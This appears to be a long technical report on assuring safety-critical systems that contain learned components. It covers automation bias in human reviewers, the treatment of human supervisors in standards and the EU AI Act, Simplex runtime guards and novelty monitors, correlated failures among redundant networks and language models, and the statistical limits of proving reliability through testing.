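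People may defer to wrong advice whether they think it comes from an AI or a person. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion. This distinction doesn't make the system safer, because the reviewer still misses the error.

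Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested about 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses with an early-warning tool for intensive care. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with the tool's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with notes marking relevant data, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients.

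AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its estimates were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100 percent means participants could no longer tell patients in danger from those who were not, and a larger drop means they worried more about the patients who were not in danger. They had handled some of the cases with misleading estimates easily without AI. Nearly all the participants were students, so the numbers may not apply to experienced nurses.

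Language models have produced similar results, even with doctors trained to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

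About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Over all six cases, the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, that group scored about 28 points lower on them.

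Doctors resisted errors better in a study of skin disease, but only under some conditions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the doctors first recorded their own answer. They then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

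In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. When the doctors thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The sample is small, and because the supportive sources were not assigned at random, harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a reviewer is likely to miss a wrong answer that comes with a convincing citation.

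### When people correct the system or ignore it

Chanda and colleagues also found a large average benefit, with the doctors' accuracy rising from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing the model's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers, but they also followed bad advice and abandoned 23 right ones. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of these the doctor did not adopt the model's answer.

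*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent, close to the 2 percent in the example. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one in 93 of those 120 readings, so the pathologists caught at most 27 of the errors, or about 22 percent.

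Automation bias explains only a small part of that low rate. In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, and only 12 diagnoses changed from correct to wrong. Difficult samples misled both the pathologist and the model. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, and it would remain even if the pathologist never deferred to the model. The model's errors are not a random sample of cases, so a reviewer's usual accuracy is a poor guide to c. In the same trial, assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones, so removing the model because of those 12 readings would have done far more harm than good.

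The largest study showing a benefit is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI support. The trial compared the whole reading process, including the radiologists, and did not measure how often they caught the AI's errors.

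Doctors in real clinics do not always copy a system either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer could tell which notes came from doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment. The computer did little better than guessing, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The comparison covered all the notes together, so it can't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

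Ignoring good advice can also do harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either ordinary reference material or the same material plus GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, according to Sánchez, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to better answers than their own.

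*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with more favourable results. In one, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctor and the model together did not automatically do better than the model alone in either trial.

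The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on distrust of algorithms find that people do distrust them, most strongly when those people are highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Where a model is much more accurate than its reviewer, this weakens the safety argument for letting the reviewer overrule it. But most of these comparisons use average accuracy, and a hospital might still want a person who can stop one lethal dose, even if that person also makes several small mistakes.

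### Evidence on loss of skill

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who routinely used AI to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them without it. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After it came into routine use, that rate fell to 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since a before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients.

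A later trial in Norway looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
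|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor gained any lasting skill.

The Norwegian trial is too imprecise to rule out a loss almost as large as the one reported in 2025. For the experienced doctors, its results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The two studies also counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. How much skill people lose, and how quickly, is still unknown. A company that plans for staff to take over when a system fails should measure how well they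 do the job without it.

### Cars, airliners and missile defence

Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias can come from the user, the design or the organisation. They illustrate the first with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. In 2016, Tesla's president at the time tested it and wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

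NHTSA later examined nearly 1,000 Tesla crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

Airbus and Boeing are examples of two ways to divide control between a pilot and an automated system. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing warns the pilot but lets the pilot override the warning. Both approaches have a good safety record when the manufacturer applies them consistently and trains pilots to work with them.

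Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 Max. It added software called MCAS to help keep the aircraft stable, and did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions Boeing had used to classify the hazard. In effect, Boeing's safety analysis used too high a value of c.

On an Airbus, the danger can come when the automation stops. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and struggled to work out what was happening because so many alerts were sounding. Some analysts thought reliance on automation had also weakened the pilots' flying skills.

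At the organisational level, Kahn and colleagues compare two US missile defence systems with similar automatic modes. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot system, and its training emphasised repetitive drills over judgement. In 2003, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the decision to fire. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who later led the Army's work on improving operators' vigilance, attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

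The Navy trained the crews of its Aegis system to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Telling people to be sceptical of the machine would have reduced the Patriot errors but could not have prevented this one.

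Apart from Tesla's, these systems ran on conventional software, so the supervision failures did not depend on machine learning. These failures came to light because people died, and accident reports can't show how often supervisors prevent harm. The cases are still evidence against assuming that a trained person with the power to intervene will do so correctly.

### How the standards count the person

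ISO 26262 counts the driver as a safeguard through its controllability rating, which lowers the required integrity level when more drivers could avoid the harm. Suppose a fault could kill someone and the car is often in a situation where that could happen. Under the standard's guidance, the function needs level D, the strictest, if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, level C if at least 90 but fewer than 99 percent could, and level B if at least 99 percent could.

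If engineers test controllability with alert drivers and 92 percent avoid the harm, they might choose level C. But if only 45 percent would avoid it after an hour of faultless automation, the correct level is D. The rating method allows engineers to avoid this mistake by testing drivers who have become used to the automation, but they have to recognise that the automation itself changes how controllable the hazard is.

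ISO 21448 treats the same driver as a possible cause of harm, through foreseeable misuse. It requires developers to consider that drivers will read emails while driving and to reduce that risk, for example with a camera that checks where they are looking. This approach fits the Tesla crashes well but fits automation bias less well, because a driver who watches the road and trusts a wrong output is using the system as instructed. UL 4600, by contrast, excludes the vigilance of drivers who supervise automation, and the first issue of ED-324 excludes human factors.

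Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the first rule in EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The rule is a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, and it explicitly applies only to the provider. They think it falls on the wrong party, because research attributes automation bias partly to tiredness, workload, training and surroundings, which the deployer (the company or authority that uses the system) mostly controls.

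Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one concerned how the car was operated, and a warning in a manual would not have reversed it. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read this duty as including measures against automation bias, which the article doesn't mention.

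Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. If a doctor approves a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, a court can't tell from that decision alone whether the doctor deferred to the software or would have made the same mistake without it. In the pathology trial, most of the wrong diagnoses that matched the model's were ones the pathologists had also got wrong without it. The researchers could tell these errors from deference only because they had the unaided diagnoses for comparison. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work, such as whether records show that a reviewer approved each case within seconds.

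Another gap concerns systems that only support a human decision. A provider may judge for itself that some of these are not high-risk, in which case Article 14 doesn't apply. But if people usually follow the system's suggestion, the system is making the decision in practice. In a credit-scoring case under data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that a decision can count as automated if the outcome depends decisively on the machine's score, even when a person formally makes it.

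Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. They also warn against overcorrecting. A provider could comply by encouraging reviewers to reject more outputs, which raises both o and c in the earlier formula.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Awareness training is the remedy closest to the wording of the EU AI Act. In the trial in Pakistan, a 20-hour course did not prevent automation bias. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether it reduced the bias. Skill in the task itself seems to help more. In a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that those further along in their training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias. With so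 few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. Experienced readers in the mammography experiment also resisted wrong ratings more often, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

Explanations have helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the harm. Adding notes to the estimates made no significant difference to the nurses. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers from language models greatly reduced the help doctors got from them, and that showing more of the model's reasoning did not restore it.

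*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist can look at a suspicious spot that the software circles, but a busy doctor shown a citation to a long paper may judge only whether the paper seems relevant. The most useful explanations make wrong answers easier to spot. Developers need to test for this with wrong answers, because an explanation that users rate as helpful may just be persuasive.

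Showing users the system's uncertainty is a popular proposal, but there is less direct evidence that it helps. Stein, in a presentation to a safety-assessment conference, recommends telling users about uncertainty and limits at the start but reports no measured effect. The nurses saw a probability instead of a yes or no, and misleading probabilities still misled them. A probability can help only if it shows lower confidence when the model is wrong, and learned components sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence.

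Some designs make people think before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The skin-disease study used this order, and the doctors still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which the model was wrong. Deciding first may have prevented other errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer from the start. Laux and Ruschemeier mention a related idea, slowing people down, as a proposal for reducing racial bias in courts, which is weak evidence that it would help people who review AI output. A delay is also impractical when the person has little time to act, such as when a car must brake within two seconds.

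Manufacturers mostly rely on alerts to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent warnings, extra checks and suspension for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues could not yet tell whether the changes worked, and noted that owners could ignore some of them.

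No single remedy has a measured effect that engineers could enter directly into a safety calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The share of errors that supervisors catch in one hospital or car may therefore differ in another, so developers need to measure it for their own product.

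Morey and colleagues propose a method called joint activity testing for evaluating people and AI together. Testers give people a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance, because an average can hide a rare disaster. In their experience, neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, so testers can't avoid the work by selecting senior staff. They acknowledge that the method is slow and expensive and needs expert planning.

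A standard could require such a test before engineers claim any credit for a supervisor, and could set the credit to zero where the person has too little time or information to judge the output. Testers need roughly 140 wrong outputs to measure a 90 percent catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. A model that errs in 2 percent of cases would take 7,000 cases to produce them, so planting errors keeps the test to a practical size. But planted errors make mistakes more common than in normal use, and people watch more carefully when a system often fails. The measured catch rate is then likely to be too high, unless testers spread the errors thinly through ordinary work over several months.

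## Can conventional safeguards contain a learned component's errors?

An automatic safeguard doesn't get tired or defer to a wrong output, as a human supervisor may. The factory robot described earlier could use a learned controller that nobody had assured, because a separate stop kept its arm inside a permitted zone. That argument is strong when the danger depends on something a simple device can measure, such as speed, distance or altitude. It is much weaker when the safeguard has to identify an object, because the safeguard then usually needs its own learned component, which may fail on the same inputs as the one it guards.

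### The Simplex pattern

Many such safeguards follow a pattern called Simplex, which pairs a controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have verified. Its developer, the computer scientist Lui Sha, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with the example of sorting a list. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. A checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

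Nobody can check in the same way whether a steering command is correct, but engineers can check whether the machine could still reach safety after carrying it out. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can also keep the machine within the limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but the state is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

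A Simplex system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller, which can be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The switching logic predicts the state that the machine would be in a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. The switching logic checks whether that state is recoverable.
4. If it is, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over, for example by braking.

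Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed v of 2 metres per second and can brake at a rate a of 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 1 metre

If the switching logic runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. At full speed it therefore has to start braking when an obstacle is 1.2 metres away. The robot starts in a recoverable state and every permitted command leads to another recoverable state, so it never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

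This proof assumes that the robot measures speed and distance correctly and that the brakes work as calculated. A wet floor that halved the braking force would double the stopping distance. Engineers can add a margin, but a large margin makes the simple controller interrupt safe work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that quick ways of calculating the switching point can be too cautious for this reason. Sha adds that the complex controller must not be able to corrupt or delay the simple one.

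### Guards that only have to measure

The pattern suits a speed limit, because the guard only compares two numbers. It also suits a protected zone around a robot. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever enters the zone, and it doesn't need to distinguish a person from a trolley, because the robot can stop for both. Engineers can assure guards like these under existing functional safety standards.

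Aircraft provide the best practical evidence. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha says the complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the simpler one could stabilize it.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain heights, so it can avoid a mountain without having to recognise it in a camera image. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

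In September 2024, engineers tested a newer guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The guard smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits.

Both guards were correcting a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues note that this kind of guard makes no assumptions about the controller it supervises, so much of the evidence should carry over to a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the backup can be a neural network too. The system checks each backup plan before relying on it, and if the backup can't find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one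 that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues proved that these checks prevent collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

ASTM, a standards organisation, already has a standard for such guards on unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues favour using these guards but do not think they remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

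### When the guard has to recognise a pedestrian

A delivery robot moving at walking pace can stop for a plastic bag as well as for a child, but a car on a motorway that braked hard for every bag would endanger the people behind it. The car has to distinguish the two, and it has to react before a pedestrian reaches its path, so measuring the distance to objects straight ahead is not enough. A safeguard that met both requirements would need to recognise people and predict their movements, which is the task engineers gave the learned component because nobody could specify it.

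Engineers can instead build a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the component's outputs during use and triggers a safe response if they look wrong. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to be more than 80 percent confident about any pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 90 percent of camera frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times without giving a warning of its own. The monitor caught 29 of these failures.

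In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the detector must never call a real pedestrian a statue. They can apply this rule in a simulator, which records what each object is. On a road, the monitor would need its own way to recognise pedestrians. The Tempe car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so the original rule might not have applied to her. A rule against labels that keep changing could have raised an alarm. Monitors of this kind are therefore better at catching inconsistent outputs than consistently wrong ones.

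A guard that checks only a vehicle's immediate safety can miss wrong decisions that don't bring it close to a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated cars that received faulty high-level commands, such as a wrong target lane or speed, and found that this kind of guard was not enough. A similar guard might let a Waymo car enter an empty lane that workers had closed with cones. A guard also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine.

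### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data instead of judging the output. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when the input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably. They also hold that no such detector can be perfect.

Their reason lies in how neural networks represent images. A network turns each image x into a list of numbers, z(x), that describes the features it has learned. A typical novelty detector measures how far this list is from the lists for the training images and raises an alarm when

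distance( z(x), training data ) > threshold

But a network learns only the features that help with its training task. Suppose a network learned to tell lorries from cars by their height and length, and no lorry in the training images had a load sticking out sideways. For a lorry with such a load, it may produce nearly the same numbers as for an ordinary one. The distance is then close to zero, and no threshold would separate the two. The National Academies describe this as novelty along a direction that did not vary in the training data. Training on more varied data reduces the problem, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

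The detector is also hard to test. Once engineers have collected unfamiliar images, they usually want to train the component on them, which makes the images familiar to it. They can hold some back for testing, but the measured accuracy applies to future unfamiliar images only if those resemble the ones they collected.

A detector that checks whether a system is within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) has a related weakness. A car restricted to clear weather could use its camera to check for fog. If the camera software fails to detect the fog, the car may keep driving in conditions its maker excluded, still guided by the same camera.

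### False alarms and needless stops

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

Only about 2 percent of alarms are real. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the detector would raise an alarm about every two seconds.

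To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent without missing any more unfamiliar inputs. If they raised the alarm threshold, they would get fewer false alarms but miss more of those inputs. They could instead wait for three alarms in a row before responding. This would work very well if false alarms were independent of one another, but consecutive pictures of a street are nearly identical, so a false alarm on one is likely to recur on the next. Waiting also delays the response to a real danger.

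If the system stopped at every alarm, it would make about 53 needless stops for each useful one. The detector would then make the system safer only if an unfamiliar input that goes unnoticed does, on average, more than 53 times as much harm as a needless stop. A factory robot could easily meet that condition, since stopping it mostly just delays production. A car on a motorway might not, because hard braking can cause a crash and many unfamiliar inputs, such as an odd billboard, are harmless. Slowing down slightly instead of stopping reduces the harm from each false alarm.

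Needless interventions can also lead people to weaken or disable the guard, as when Uber delayed its car's emergency braking. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Researchers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

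Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. If each scenario represented one trip, a fleet making 100,000 trips a week would have 3,600 needless interventions at that rate.

### Redundancy and the beta factor

Engineers often add a second channel that can do the job if the first one fails. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Common-cause failures make this figure far too optimistic. The usual way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

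P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 10,000 demands |
| 50% | 2,000 demands |

If the channels share a tenth of their failures, the second channel makes the system about 10 times safer, not 1,000 times. A third channel would barely help, because in this model a common cause disables every channel.

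Even for ordinary equipment, β can be higher than engineers assume. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the IEC 61508 range as 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 percent for field equipment such as sensors and valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and suggested values from 11 to 20 percent for valves, detectors and other equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an industry handbook. The number of shared failures varied greatly between installations, so these figures are only a starting point.

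### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Two copies of a program fail together, so engineers have tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write different versions and the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

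Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible orders of the points when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The specification was clear, but the programmers had misunderstood the same piece of geometry.

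Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper covered one small application. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later thought minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

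The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). But language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

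Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match, whereas Knight and Leveson counted how often programs fail together. Matching errors are especially harmful when engineers use disagreement between two models as an alarm, since no alarm sounds if both give the same wrong answer. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs. If a developer replaces both models with more accurate ones, there may therefore be fewer errors, but the comparison may miss a larger share of them.

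When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

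### Redundant cameras, sensors and networks

Perception systems show the same pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two ways of adding redundancy to a car in a driving simulator. One gave the same neural network pictures from five cameras mounted close together, and the other gave one camera's pictures to five different networks. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

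| Set-up | Errors that every version made | Detections that every version got right |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| One network, five cameras | 9.7% | 68.7% |
| Five networks, one camera | 4.4% | 62.8% |

Using different networks helped more than adding cameras. But all five networks were still wrong together 4.4 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent if each had made errors 19.4 percent of the time independently. No voting rule could get the error rate below 4.4 percent, because a vote can't recover an answer that none of the networks gave. An actual vote would do worse, since the networks disagreed on about a third of the detections and the car has no way to determine which one is right. If it braked at every disagreement, it would stop constantly. These were small networks with far more errors than a carmaker would accept, so the comparison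 between set-ups is more useful than the error rates.

The rate of shared errors also depended on which networks were paired. Pairs from the YOLO family of designs shared errors on about 15 percent of detections, while the best pair of different designs shared errors on 7 percent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), by researchers at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, also found that similar designs trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. In its image tests, the errors of networks built specifically for images were only weakly related to those of other types of model. Developers can therefore reduce shared errors by choosing different designs, and probably by using separately collected data.

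Using different kinds of sensor gives further protection, because low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this protection can fail when the fault lies in software or calibration. A frozen frame or a delay can corrupt the data before the system combines data from different sensors, and a calibration fault can shift an object's position while each sensor appears to work normally. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can also both fail to separate a stationary object from the background, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). It concludes that engineers can often reduce such shared causes of failure but not eliminate them.

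No handbook can supply a reliable β for two particular neural networks, so developers have to run both on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. A test with 100,000 demands should produce about ten joint failures if the true rate is one in 10,000, but most likely none if it is one in a million. A standard could allow credit for independence only when developers have measured it this way. The count would still apply only to the test conditions, and joint failures are likely to cluster in the unusual conditions that a test covers least.

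## Can testing and field data supply enough evidence?

Test driving can show within a few million miles whether a driverless car injures people less often than human drivers do, but nobody can run a test long enough to show that a component fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can supplement the test data with simulation or prior knowledge, but each method adds assumptions, and every software update makes earlier results less relevant.

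Safety cases for learned components depend on testing and field data more than those for ordinary software do. Assessors can't review a trained network line by line, so much of the evidence for its safety comes from counting its failures.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

Engineers usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n hours without a failure, they can therefore claim that

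λ ≤ 3 / n

A test of 3,000 hours without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had more than a 95 percent chance of failing during the test. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years.

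A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a different statistical method and similarly finds that each further failure requires much more testing.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

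Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have a reported rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that an automated vehicle's rate is no higher.

### The original argument about software

Engineers already had this dispute about aircraft software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

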